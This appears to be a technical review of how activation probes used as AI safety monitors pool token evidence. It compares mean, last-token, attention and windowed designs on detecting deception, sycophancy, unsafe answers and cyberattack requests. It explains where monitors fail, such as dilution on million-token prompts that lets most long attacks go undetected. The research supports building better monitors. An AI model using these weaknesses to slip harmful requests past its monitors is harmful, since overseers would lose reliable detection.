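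The experiment used 60 datasets, but 46 is the only total up to 60 that fits all three percentages, with 1, 9 and 4 wins respectively. The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% therefore seems to reflect a difference of only five datasets. It is also indirect evidence about attention pooling, because it shows that access to every token accounted for a good part of the autoencoders' apparent advantage, but not how much attention pooling gains over using the last token.

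The scores for individual datasets are more informative, and they show both gains and losses. The attention probe raised the AUC from 0.722 to 0.812 on hate speech and from 0.780 to 0.872 on deciding whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. The place names include "Inwood Basketball Courts", where the informative word comes first and the last word could belong to any borough. On deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning, however, the attention probe scored 0.867 and the last-token probe 0.891. The language model can compare the two sentences as it processes the second one and carry the result forward, but a weighted average of token scores can't make that comparison by itself.

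On many of the other datasets, both probes scored above 0.99, leaving almost no room for improvement. In one of them, the task is to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The phrase can be anywhere in the sentence, yet the last-token probe reached an AUC of 1.000 and the attention probe 0.998.

### Evidence moves inside the model

The "living room" example shows that evidence can have different positions in the text and in the activations. A probe takes only the activations as input, and the model may already have carried the evidence to the last token. *ReLope* (2026) measures how this changes from layer to layer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 28-layer model that accepts both text and images. The task is to predict whether the model's answer to a question about an image will be correct, using activations computed before it answers.

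At layer 4, a linear probe on the mean of the text tokens had an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.642 for a probe on the last token. The mean still led by 0.018 at layer 12, but the last token was ahead by 0.719 to 0.707 at layer 16 and by 0.820 to 0.764 at layer 24. These figures come from a single training run per setting, but the trend is clear. More of the usable evidence appears at the last position in later layers, so the best fixed rule depends on the layer as well as the task.

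This casts some doubt on the last token's poor results on high-stakes conversations. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by testing mean-pooled probes, and that layer is proportionally earlier in the network than the point where the last token took the lead in Qwen. The last token might have done better at a later layer. But Bajwa and Poesio used layer 20 of 32 for the same task, and the last token still did worst on unfamiliar conversations.

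*ReLope* goes on to compare attention pooling with the last token on five benchmarks and three models. The same type of small neural network classifies the result in both cases, so neither is a linear probe. Attention pooling had the higher AUROC in 12 of the 15 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.025:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (general reasoning) | +0.018 | +0.025 | +0.029 |
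| A-OKVQA (questions about photographs) | +0.021 | −0.006 | +0.041 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | +0.025 | +0.049 | +0.052 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | +0.039 | +0.038 | +0.043 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | −0.009 | −0.013 | +0.020 |

This is the most consistent advantage for learned weighting in any of these studies, but it may not carry over to text. On A-OKVQA, the researchers replaced each photograph with a written caption and retrained the probes. With Qwen, the gain from learned weighting fell from 0.021 to 0.0006. A probe on the last token alone scored higher with captions than with photographs (0.853 against 0.819), which left little for attention pooling to add.

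A possible explanation is that the model gathers evidence at the last token more completely from written words than from an image. Image tokens alone do not seem to be the cause, because adding an unrelated photograph to the caption lowered the last-token score only to 0.847. However, the comparison is weakened because the model answered 79% of the questions correctly with photographs and 69% with captions, so the probes had different sets of correct answers to predict.

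The gain also shrank on unfamiliar data. With Qwen, attention pooling beat the last token by an average of 0.019 when training and test questions came from the same benchmark, but by 0.006 when the probes were trained on four benchmarks and tested on the fifth. The tendency was stronger for the high-stakes probes on Llama-3.1-8B, where the attention probe was slightly ahead of the mean on familiar data and behind it on unfamiliar data. A query learns which tokens mattered in the training texts, and different tokens may matter in other texts.

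### What makes a comparison fair

The design of an experiment can create or hide differences of one or two hundredths. A common mistake is to train the value vector v under one aggregation rule and then use it to evaluate another. When a training example changes v, it moves v along the final token's activation under the last-token rule, the average activation under the mean, and the highest-scoring token's activation under the maximum. A vector trained only on final tokens can give arbitrary scores to other tokens, and under the maximum a single stray high score decides the result.

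Such a mismatch lowered the AUROC of the last-token directions in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* by up to 0.10 when they were scored with the maximum. When the researchers switched to the mean instead, they also recomputed the direction from averaged activations, and the AUROC stayed within 0.016 of the last-token result. These comparisons show that a fixed rule can look up to 0.10 worse than the alternative when the direction wasn't trained for that rule. They don't show that the mean is a better rule than the maximum, because the first comparison changed only the scoring and the second changed both steps. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this problem by training each of their six probes under its own rule.

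The baseline also has to be sensible. Kantamneni and colleagues trace the apparent success of autoencoder probes to earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who took the maximum of each autoencoder feature over all tokens and built the baseline by doing the same to each entry of the ordinary activations. The maximum is meaningful for an autoencoder feature, which is supposed to represent something by itself, but a single activation entry usually doesn't. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the maximum of each entry works badly, and they conclude that researchers should put as much effort into optimising baselines as into the method they are testing.

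Equal effort is hard to define for these probes. Kramár and colleagues gave every type of probe 100 attempts. An attention probe can gain from each attempt, but a linear probe with a fixed average gains little because it reaches the same result from every starting point. Bajwa and Poesio compared an average of three attention probes with a single logistic probe, giving the attention probes a slight advantage. EleutherAI trained the two kinds with different algorithms, using 500 steps for attention probes and 2,000 for probes with fixed rules. McKenzie and colleagues tuned each type of probe over a range of settings, but warn that their search was not exhaustive and that a longer one might change the ranking.

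The choice of layer tends to favour the fixed rules. McKenzie and colleagues and Bajwa and Poesio both chose the layer using a mean-pooled probe. *ReLope* uses the layer where the last token did best. None of these studies searched for the best layer for the attention probe, so they may understate how well it can perform.

Close results are harder to judge when a paper reports only a separate error range for each probe. Two probes tested on the same texts tend to do worse on the same ones, so the difference between their scores is more certain than either score. A paired test takes this into account by resampling the texts and recomputing the difference each time. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports such tests, and a difference of 0.015 on 500 reviews was not significant after correction. Bajwa and Poesio report only a separate interval for each probe, so it is unclear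 how much confidence to place in the mean's lead of 0.019 on their 2,984 conversations.

In practice, the most important baseline is the better of the mean and last-token probes, as judged on held-out examples. Anyone building a monitor can train both with little compute and make this choice. Bajwa and Poesio's scores for logistic probes allow a rough test of it. On held-out data from the training source, the mean does better for deception and high stakes, and the last token does better for sycophancy. On unfamiliar data, the selected probes score 0.722 for deception, 0.774 for high stakes and 0.847 for sycophancy, an average of 0.781. The attention probe scores 0.685, 0.755 and 0.861, an average of 0.767.

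Adding the attention probe to the candidates would not have helped. For high stakes, it had the best score on familiar data, so the policy would have selected it, and the score on the real conversations would have dropped by 0.019. Sycophancy was the only behaviour where it beat the selected fixed rule on unfamiliar data, but there it scored 0.001 below the last-token rule on familiar data, so the policy would not have selected it.

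## When does learned weighting do worse than a plain average?

An attention probe with a zero query weights every token equally, so it can reproduce a mean-pooled probe. The best possible attention probe therefore fits the training texts at least as well as the best mean-pooled probe. In several experiments, however, mean pooling did better on new texts, especially when there were few training examples.

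### Why a better fit can give a worse probe

One reason is that training may not find the best q and v, because fitting them together is not a convex problem. The more important reason is that a probe can fit its training texts perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Suppose there are N training texts and each activation has d entries. Choosing v to give every text's average activation a particular score means solving N linear equations in d unknowns, which is normally possible if N is no larger than d. The mean-pooled probe can then classify every training text correctly, and so can a probe with almost any other query. McKenzie and colleagues had about 8,000 training messages and activations with 8,192 entries, so a perfect fit to their full training set would not have shown that the query was good.

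Training favours queries that reach a low loss in fewer steps or with smaller weights. But each label applies to a whole text and doesn't show which tokens matter. If "Tuesday" happens to appear mostly in positive examples, a query that singles it out may lower the training loss as much as one that finds real evidence. Such coincidences are more common when there are fewer training texts.

A query that has learned coincidences in the training data makes the probe worse even if v is right. Suppose the evidence is spread evenly over n tokens and each token's score carries independent noise with variance 1. The noise variance is 1/n for a plain average and a_1² + … + a_n² for an average with weights a_1, …, a_n. If the coincidences give the attention logits a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, this sum is about 2.7/n for a long text. The attention probe is then as noisy as a plain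 average over 37% of the tokens.

### Small training sets

McKenzie and colleagues trained several kinds of probe to convergence on training sets of different sizes. The mean probe had the highest average AUROC when trained on the smaller sets, and the attention and softmax probes overtook it only once they had enough training data.

The attention and softmax probes both needed more data than the mean probe. Unlike the mean probe, both learn how to weight the tokens. The attention probe's extra vector can't be the only reason, because the softmax probe has no more weights than the mean probe. In the softmax probe, an error in v distorts the token scores and also moves weight towards the tokens whose scores are too high.

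When labelled examples from the intended setting are scarce, starting from a probe trained on plentiful data of another kind helps. McKenzie and colleagues took attention and softmax probes trained on their synthetic messages and trained them for 20 more epochs on a few examples from the evaluation datasets. As few as 32 examples improved performance. Training only on evaluation examples gave worse results, even with 256 of them. The experiment doesn't show whether an attention probe would overtake a mean probe trained the same way.

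The choice of optimiser also affects the comparison. EleutherAI trained mean probes with both AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and LBFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss and suits smooth convex problems. The mean probes did better with LBFGS. An attention probe with eight heads beat the AdamW-trained mean probe on every MOSAIC dataset, but it beat the LBFGS-trained one on most but not all of them. McKenzie and colleagues used AdamW for every probe. Their mean probe was only slightly behind the attention probe on the development data, and a better optimiser might have closed some of that gap.

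### Rare positives and long replies

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports the clearest case of attention pooling doing worse than a plain average. Six language models answered 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, with up to 800 tokens per answer. Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, labelled each answer, and probes learned to predict the label from the activations of the answer's tokens.

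Each probe had 600 training examples, and few of them were unsafe. The counts in this table assume that the training examples contained the same share of unsafe answers as the full 1,000:

| Model | BeaverTails, unsafe | Unsafe training examples | Toxic-chat, unsafe | Unsafe training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 22 | 9.7% | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.6% | 40 | 9.4% | 56 |
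| Mistral-7B | 12.2% | 73 | 10.7% | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 28 | 9.3% | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.0% | 12 | 8.7% | 52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.5% | 27 | 11.3% | 68 |

The researchers replaced each token's activations with 600 "anchored" features so that a probe could move from one model to another. Each feature is the angle between the token's activations and the activations for one reference prompt. With these features, a single-head attention probe had a much lower AUROC than a mean probe on both datasets. This was true on the model that supplied the training data and on the other models.

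The researchers suspected that learned weighting did worse because unsafe answers were rare. A probe can achieve a low loss by classifying nearly every answer as safe, and training then does little to move the query toward the tokens that make an answer unsafe. Batching makes this worse because, with 12 unsafe examples among 600 and 64 examples per batch, about a quarter of the batches contain no unsafe answer.

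Class balancing, which gives the rare class more weight in the loss, helped the attention probe substantially. It did little for the mean probe, whose AUROC changed by +0.004 on BeaverTails and −0.002 on Toxic-chat when tested on the same model, and by −0.021 and −0.009 when moved to other models. Balancing would have little effect if it mainly changed the constant b, which shifts every score equally and so doesn't change the ranking. The contrast between the probes supports the researchers' explanation. However, they chose the stopping point of the balanced attention probes by AUROC and mention only validation loss for the basic set-up, so some of the improvement may come from the different stopping criterion.

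The attention probe still did worse after balancing. The gap was small for BeaverTails probes moved to other models, but clear in the other comparisons and in the share of unsafe answers caught at a 10% false positive rate.

Answer length also mattered. On BeaverTails, the balanced attention probe nearly matched the mean on short answers but did substantially worse on long ones, possibly because it put most of its weight on a few tokens. It would then gain little from the extra tokens in a longer answer, while the mean would use them to average out noise. Toxic-chat fits this explanation less well, because its largest gap after balancing was on answers of medium length.

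Rare labels and long answers can't fully explain the failure, because with the same answers and labels but the models' ordinary activations, the attention probe came close to mean pooling in both AUROC and low-false-positive performance. The anchored features must therefore have contributed, but the researchers leave open whether the remaining cause is the amount of data, the regularisation or something else. For a monitor that uses ordinary activations, this experiment is a reason for caution about class imbalance, but it doesn't show that attention pooling usually fails under it.

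### Why weight can collect on a single token

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, prove that training can push a softmax towards one token even when an even spread would do equally well. They study a simplified attention layer with a fixed classifier. Training can change each token's logit and the vector that each token contributes to the average. If the fixed classifier has length one and the correct label is positive, the token scores s_j and logits u_j change over training time t as follows:

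ds_j/dt = γ a_j

du_j/dt = γ a_j (s_j − f)

γ = 1/(1 + e^f) measures how far the prediction is from certainty. The second equation raises the logits of tokens that score above the average f and lowers the others. A token with a higher logit gets more weight, so by the first equation its score rises faster, which raises its logit further. This feedback loop favours whichever token had the highest score at the start.

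Varre and colleagues prove that this token's weight tends to one and all the other weights tend to zero. The proof assumes that:

- all logits start at zero and no two tokens start with the same score;
- the loss is logistic, which is the cross-entropy for a yes-or-no question;
- training follows gradient flow, meaning gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

With squared error, the gradient fades sooner and the weights become only partly concentrated.

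The theorem gives the direction of the drift but no useful speed. Let δ be the smallest difference between any two starting scores, and G(t) the total of γ up to time t. The ratio of any other weight to the largest is at most

1 / (1 + δ G(t)/n)

With 100 tokens and δ = 0.01, this bound guarantees a ratio below one tenth only once G exceeds 90,000, and G grows no faster than the logarithm of training time. The drift can be much faster than the bound, as in the simulations of Varre and colleagues, but a real training run always ends before reaching the limit.

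An attention probe meets some of these conditions, since its query often starts at zero, its random value vectors give the tokens different scores, and it normally uses the logistic loss. But the theorem keeps the classifier fixed while the token vectors change, whereas a probe changes its classifier v and keeps the activations fixed.

This makes no difference in the special case of a single positive text whose activations all have length one and are at right angles to one another, with no constant b. Gradient flow then changes v by γ(a_1 x_1 + … + a_n x_n). The dot product of x_j with this change is γ a_j, because x_j·x_j is 1 and the other products are zero. The same step for q gives γ a_j (s_j − f). These are the theorem's two equations, so the weight of one token tends to one here too.

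Real activations overlap, and a probe's single query is trained on thousands of texts with both labels, whose gradients partly cancel. Varre and colleagues also note that their proof requires the gradient to point in one fixed direction, although the drift persisted in experiments where it did not. The theorem therefore explains why a probe's weight tends to concentrate, but it does not predict that all the weight will end up on one token.

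Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found some direct evidence of this tendency in probes. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, they trained small language models on simple stories, then trained probes to predict each story's theme, topic, style and narrative feature. Softmax pooling was often "fixating on only a single token". They used about 260,000 stories to train the probes, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely cause.

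The plain average did poorly in their experiments too, probably because it could not filter out uninformative tokens. By far the best method was a weighted average without a softmax, which in this report's notation is

f = (u_1 s_1 + … + u_n s_n) / n

Here the weight is proportional to the logit, so a logit of 4 gets only four times the weight of a logit of 1, compared with about 20 times under a softmax. Weights can also be negative and need not sum to one. Finke and colleagues describe these comparisons without giving scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

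### When the mean already works well

Concentrating weight on a few tokens should do the most harm when the useful information is spread over many. *WildFin* (Grassick, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study of fish behaviour, may be an example. The study used frozen vision models to turn underwater video into sets of vectors, combined each set with either a plain mean or a single learned query, and passed the result to a two-layer network that classified the behaviour. CoralCam is footage from fixed cameras on a reef, and FishFollow is footage from divers following one fish.

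The table gives the F1 score with mean pooling and the change from using attention instead, both averaged over the behaviours. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected.

| Vision model | CoralCam, mean | Change with attention | FishFollow, mean | Change with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 0.241 | +0.068 | 0.368 | +0.010 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.238 | +0.092 | 0.365 | +0.015 |
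| ResNet50 | 0.250 | +0.036 | 0.350 | +0.011 |
| VideoMAE-B | 0.193 | +0.169 | 0.339 | +0.031 |
| VideoMAE-L | 0.244 | +0.207 | 0.355 | +0.032 |
| V-JEPA-2-L | 0.356 | −0.115 | 0.375 | −0.004 |

Attention pooling helped five of the six models on both datasets. The exception, V-JEPA-2-L, also had the highest mean-pooling score on both. Grassick and colleagues suggest that training it to predict representations of hidden parts of a video encourages it to spread information across tokens. A single query may then put too much weight on a few tokens and lose the information in the others.

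This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how V-JEPA-2-L distributes information, and the loss on FishFollow is too small to support the idea. The large loss comes from one dataset of 12 videos. They also chose the best configuration for each pooling method separately, so a difference between two entries may partly reflect how each configuration handles rare behaviours. The result applies only to simple attention pooling, whereas V-JEPA-2 is designed for a more elaborate form.

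Learned weighting can also improve classification but produce vectors that are less effective at changing a model's answers. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect combinations of colour and shape in three models that process images and text. Attention probes classified more accurately than mean probes. But when the researchers added the learned vectors to the models' activations to change their answers, the vectors from mean probes worked better than those from attention probes trained without extra regularisation. This may be because v in an attention probe only has to give correct scores to the tokens that the query selects, so it may describe the concept less well on other tokens. This matters less for a monitor, which only has to classify.

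### How well do the remedies work?

The simplest precaution is to start the query at or near zero, as EleutherAI and *ReLope* do. The probe may then stay close to a plain average if training stops early, but neither study compares this with an ordinary random start. Even when training starts from equal weights, it can end with all the weight on one token, as a theorem by Varre and colleagues shows.

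Weight decay shrinks the learned parameters towards zero at every training step. Shrinking the query brings the weighting closer to a plain average. Weight decay also shrinks v, which makes the predictions less confident. EleutherAI chose the decay strength from four values by cross-validation, but didn't report how much this helped.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 improved AUROC slightly but did not close the gap to the mean. But this was a weak test. The probes trained for at most 20 passes through 600 examples in batches of 64, or about 200 updates. With a step size of 0.001, the stronger setting shrinks a weight by only 0.01% per update, or about 2% over the whole run. A strong penalty on the query alone would test more directly whether staying near the mean helps.

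The evidence for using several heads is better, since extra heads improved EleutherAI's results against the mean on MOSAIC. EleutherAI also measured how evenly the weights were spread, using entropy:

H = −(a_1 ln a_1 + … + a_n ln a_n)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and ln n when all n tokens share it equally. Dividing the entropy by ln n makes it comparable across texts of different lengths. For the earlier four-token example, with weights of 0.87 and three times 0.043, this ratio is 0.38. In EleutherAI's probes, the ratio generally rose with the number of heads, so each head's weights became less concentrated.

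Varre and colleagues found a related benefit in small transformers trained to classify sequences in which every token revealed the class. With one layer and one head, changing one token was often enough to flip the prediction, even though all the others still indicated the correct class. This effect gradually disappeared as they added heads and layers, which they attribute to different heads concentrating on different tokens. These models learned their own representations, so the result applies to probes only by analogy.

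The remaining remedy is to average the scores of several probes trained from different random starts. If three probes make independent errors with equal variance, averaging their scores cuts that variance to a third. Bajwa and Poesio averaged three attention probes, while Kramár and colleagues instead used validation data to pick the best of many starts. Averaging before the sigmoid gives the same result as one probe with three heads, each with its value vector divided by three. This differs from an ordinary three-head probe only in that the heads are trained separately.

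Their comparison does not show how much averaging the three attention probes contributed, but the averaged probe still did worse than the mean probe on the real high-stakes conversations. Averaging reduces errors that differ from one starting point to the next, but all three probes learned from the same texts, so they can share errors caused by coincidences in those texts.

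## What goes wrong on very long inputs, and what fixes it?

An attention probe trained on short texts can fail almost completely on very long ones. In a test on Gemini prompts of nearly a million tokens, one such probe missed 88% of requests for help with a cyberattack, compared with 10% of short requests. This is probably because every extra token takes a share of the attention weight, and a query trained on short texts doesn't give the relevant tokens enough extra weight to compensate. The most successful remedies either limit how many tokens share the weight or train the probe on long inputs, which takes much more compute.

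### How fast does the weight disappear?

Take again the text in which one token scores 4 and has a query logit of 3, while every other token scores −1 and has a logit of 0. In a text of n tokens, the weight of the telling token is

a = e^3 / (e^3 + n − 1)

and the score of the text is f = 4a − (1 − a) = 5a − 1. The last column of the table gives the logit that the telling token would need in order to hold half the weight.

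| Tokens in the text | Weight of the telling token | Score f | Logit needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 3.35 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.17 | −0.16 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | −0.90 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | −1.00 | 13.8 |

For an informative token to hold half the attention weight among n tokens, its exponentiated logit must equal the sum of all the others. If the other logits are equal, its logit must exceed theirs by ln(n − 1). This margin grows slowly, doubling between a thousand tokens and a million, but training on short texts puts little pressure on the query to produce a larger margin than those texts require. With the same margin, a token that gets half the weight among 1,000 tokens gets about 0.1% among 900,000.

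The margin also depends on how many tokens carry the evidence. If k tokens carry it and have the same logit, the margin is ln((n − k)/k), or 10.7 for a 20-token request in a 900,000-token prompt. A longer input therefore does no harm if the evidence grows in proportion. *LongGuard* (2026) found this pattern in guardrail models, which are language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. As harmless text around an unsafe passage grew, the model's last token paid less attention to the passage. When the researchers repeated the passage throughout the text, its share of attention was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250.

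In real text the surrounding tokens' logits vary, which lowers the telling token's weight further because the highest logits dominate the sum of exponentials. If those logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the telling token's logit must be another 2 higher to keep the same weight. A very high token score could compensate for a low weight, but in the 1,000-token example the telling token would have to score about 50 just to bring the text's score up to zero.

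### The test on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues measured this effect while developing probes to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training set contained 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 conversations that become malicious over several turns. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks, which had fewer than 10,000 tokens each.

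To make the long test prompts, the researchers combined short requests with the code of several software projects, up to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last project. The researchers discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the same requests appeared in the short training data.

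The validation data, used to choose among 100 random starts of each probe and to set the threshold, contained no long prompts. The overall test error is a weighted average over nine test sets, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on benign questions about security.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts | Overall test error |
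|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack. A 50-token request makes up 0.006% of a 900,000-token prompt, so its tokens would have to score 18,000 points above the surrounding code to raise the mean by one point. The attention probe's learned weighting helped only a little. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the mean probe missed 229 and the attention probe 203. The rolling-window probe missed seven and the moving-average probe four, a difference of only three prompts.

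In Kramár and colleagues' table, the attention probe missed most of the long attacks and raised no false alarms on long benign prompts. This contradicts their statement that softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", since they use "overtriggering" to mean false alarms on benign text. The results fit better with their explanation that the remedy works by preventing dilution of the signal.

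Part of the failure may come from the threshold. Dilution pulls the score of a long prompt towards the average score of the surrounding code, whether or not the prompt contains an attack. A threshold chosen on short prompts can be too high for long ones, which would explain the many misses and no false alarms. A separate threshold for long prompts would catch some attacks if they still scored slightly above benign prompts of the same length. Error rates at a single threshold can't show whether they did.

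The overall error is also a poor measure of performance on long attacks. The published figures are consistent with averaging the error rates within each of the three kinds and then applying the weights. Under that calculation, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate on long prompts adds 25 times as much to the overall error as a one-point rise in the share of long attacks missed. The moving-average probe's false alarms on long prompts account for 5.9 points of its 8.63% error, while the attention probe's missed long attacks account for only 1.5 points of its 3.53%.

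In an earlier version of the study, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The attention probe and the rolling-window probe then had similar overall errors (0.94% and 0.88%), even though the attention probe missed 92% of the long attacks and the rolling-window probe missed 10%. Comparing misses and false alarms directly is therefore a better way to choose a monitor for long inputs.

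### Taking the maximum

The simplest way to prevent dilution is to remove the average. MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues designed for long inputs, keeps only the highest token score for each head:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

As in their attention probe, a small neural network computes the vector y_j from the activation x_j, but there is no query. Extra text can't lower a maximum, but it can add stray high scores. The table gives results for four probes that use this rule at test time.

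| How the probe was trained | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| With the maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| With softmax attention | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| With rolling-window attention | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% |

If benign tokens have independent, normally distributed scores, the highest of 1,000 scores is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million is about 4.9. A threshold that is safe for short prompts may therefore be too low for long ones. Extra heads make this worse because each head's maximum rises with length and the probe adds these maximums. This may be why the 20-head version flagged most of the benign prompts.

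The third row also has a mismatch between training and use. Training fitted v to the tokens that the query selects, but the maximum can pick any token. Training with short windows seems to reduce this problem, probably because any window can score highest during training, so v has to give reasonable scores throughout the text.

### Weighting tokens within a short window

Rolling-window attention keeps the learned query but lets each token compete only with its neighbours. For a window of w tokens ending at position t, the probe computes

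f_t = (a_(t−w+1) s_(t−w+1) + … + a_t s_t) / (a_(t−w+1) + … + a_t)

and the score of the text is the largest f_t. Kramár and colleagues used windows of ten tokens and ten heads. Dividing by the weights inside the window cancels the softmax total for the whole text, so f_t depends only on the logits and scores of those ten tokens.

In the running example, a logit of 3 gives the telling token a weight of 0.69 in a ten-token window, and the window scores 2.45. Both numbers are the same whether the text has 1,000 tokens or a million, while the ordinary attention probe's score falls to −0.90 at 1,000 tokens. The telling token needs a logit margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, to get half the window's weight, however long the text is.

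The probe's final step is still a maximum, now over roughly 900,000 overlapping windows. It raised false alarms on 1.23% of long benign prompts, while the ordinary attention probe raised none. That rate is far lower than for most probes that take the maximum over single tokens, presumably because a stray token shares its weight with nine neighbours unless the query also weights it heavily.

The rolling-window probe can't combine evidence more than ten tokens apart within one window, so it depends on the language model to combine it in the activations. On conversations that become malicious over several turns, the rolling-window probe missed 26% and the ordinary attention probe missed 36%, so the short windows didn't visibly hurt detection there. The long attacks are easier for windows because each contains a short request in one piece, so they don't show how the probe would handle a long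 coding session whose harmful purpose emerges gradually over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Designs found by automated search

Kramár and colleagues also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and tested about 2,500 designs. It arrived at the maximum without being given it. An early result was MultiMax with a learned number c_h that sets how much each head counts:

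f = Σ_h c_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

The final design adds a gate, which multiplies each token score by a positive number computed from the same token:

z_(h,j) = (v_h·y_j) · ln(1 + exp(g_h·y_j))

f = Σ_h [c_h max_j z_(h,j) − d_h min_j z_(h,j)]

Like a query, the gate vector g_h can make a token's score count for more or for almost nothing. But the probe never divides the gates by their total, so additional tokens can't reduce the influence of an informative one. The minimum keeps the most negative value in the text, and the learned numbers c_h and d_h set how much each extreme counts and in which direction. Two training penalties keep the weights small and discourage the heads from learning the same thing.

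The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.72% of long benign prompts, with an overall error of 2.53%. The early design missed 7.79%, with 1.11% false alarms and an overall error of 2.87%.

These probes learned their weights only from short prompts, but according to the appendix, the score that guided AlphaEvolve's search for the design included errors on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues argue that serious contamination is unlikely because the design also did well with another model and other datasets. However, those datasets contain short texts, so they can't show whether the search had adapted to this particular kind of long prompt.

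### Training on long inputs

The most direct remedy is to include long prompts in the training data. An ordinary attention probe trained this way had the lowest overall error of any probe, at 2.38%, so the softmax formula can work on inputs of a million tokens. The probe's long-input error rates are inconsistent with the prompt counts that match the other rows (231 attacks and 812 benign prompts), so it may have been tested on slightly different prompts.

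Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The main obstacle is memory. If each activation had 8,192 two-byte entries, as it could in Llama-3.3-70B, a single million-token prompt would fill 16 gigabytes at one layer. The full set of long activations did not fit in memory even on Google's large clusters of accelerator chips, so the researchers had to write their own system to move data in and out during training.

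A 22-fold increase may be acceptable for one final probe, since probes take little compute to train, but it is a bigger obstacle to trying 100 random starts or 2,500 designs.

Choosing among random starts may be a fix that takes less compute. Among 100 attention probes trained on short prompts, the probe with the median validation error had a test error of 3.8%, and the one with the lowest validation error had 3.5%. The lowest test error among the 100 was 1.8%, below that of the selected probe of any design. Missing 88% of long attacks would alone add 1.5 percentage points to the test error, so the probe with 1.8% error almost certainly caught far more of them.

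Some starting points therefore seem to produce a query that works on long inputs, but validation on short prompts can't identify them. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mixture of validation data might bring the selected probe closer to the best one. Scoring long validation prompts with each trained probe would take much less compute than training on those prompts. The 1.8% figure is too optimistic because it comes from choosing the best of 100 probes on the test data.

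### How certain is the ranking?

Choosing the probe design mattered more than choosing among random starts. Picking the start with the lowest validation error lowered test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, but the median improvement was only 0.3 points, and the moving-average probe got slightly worse. Switching from the mean probe to rolling-window attention lowered the median test error from 6.4% to 2.7%.

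Kramár and colleagues tested whether such differences might be luck by repeatedly resampling the 100 starts of each design, selecting the best by validation error and comparing the test errors. Rolling-window attention beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of these comparisons, and the final AlphaEvolve design beat it in more than 96%. Rolling-window attention beat the AlphaEvolve design in 51%, so the study gives no reason to prefer either.

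These percentages account for variation from random starting points but not from the limited number of test prompts. The error bars are still wide, and the researchers say they can't recommend a single design. For further experiments, they chose rolling-window attention over the version that takes the maximum at test time, which had a lower error (2.50%) but much larger error bars. The two linear probes may also look worse than they should, because the same training set-up produced poor linear probes on other datasets.

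Language models that classify the prompts directly also have trouble with long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 13% and the smaller Flash Lite 55%. The paper claims that the rolling-window probe with a maximum at test time outperforms all three, but its table gives overall errors of 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro, both below the probe's 2.50%.

The probe's advantage is that it costs more than 10,000 times less to run than a language model, so Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. The most accurate version passed about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone.

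### Linear scores with fixed smoothing

Anthropic's probes for detecting requests about weapons score each token linearly and combine the scores with a fixed rule, so no query has to adapt to the length of the text. In 2025 Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. They measured how well each method ranked prompts at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

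The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate language model tested, which needs 0.6% of the main model's computation. The same linear probe with an exponential moving average instead of a mean did better than a separate language model that needs 2%.

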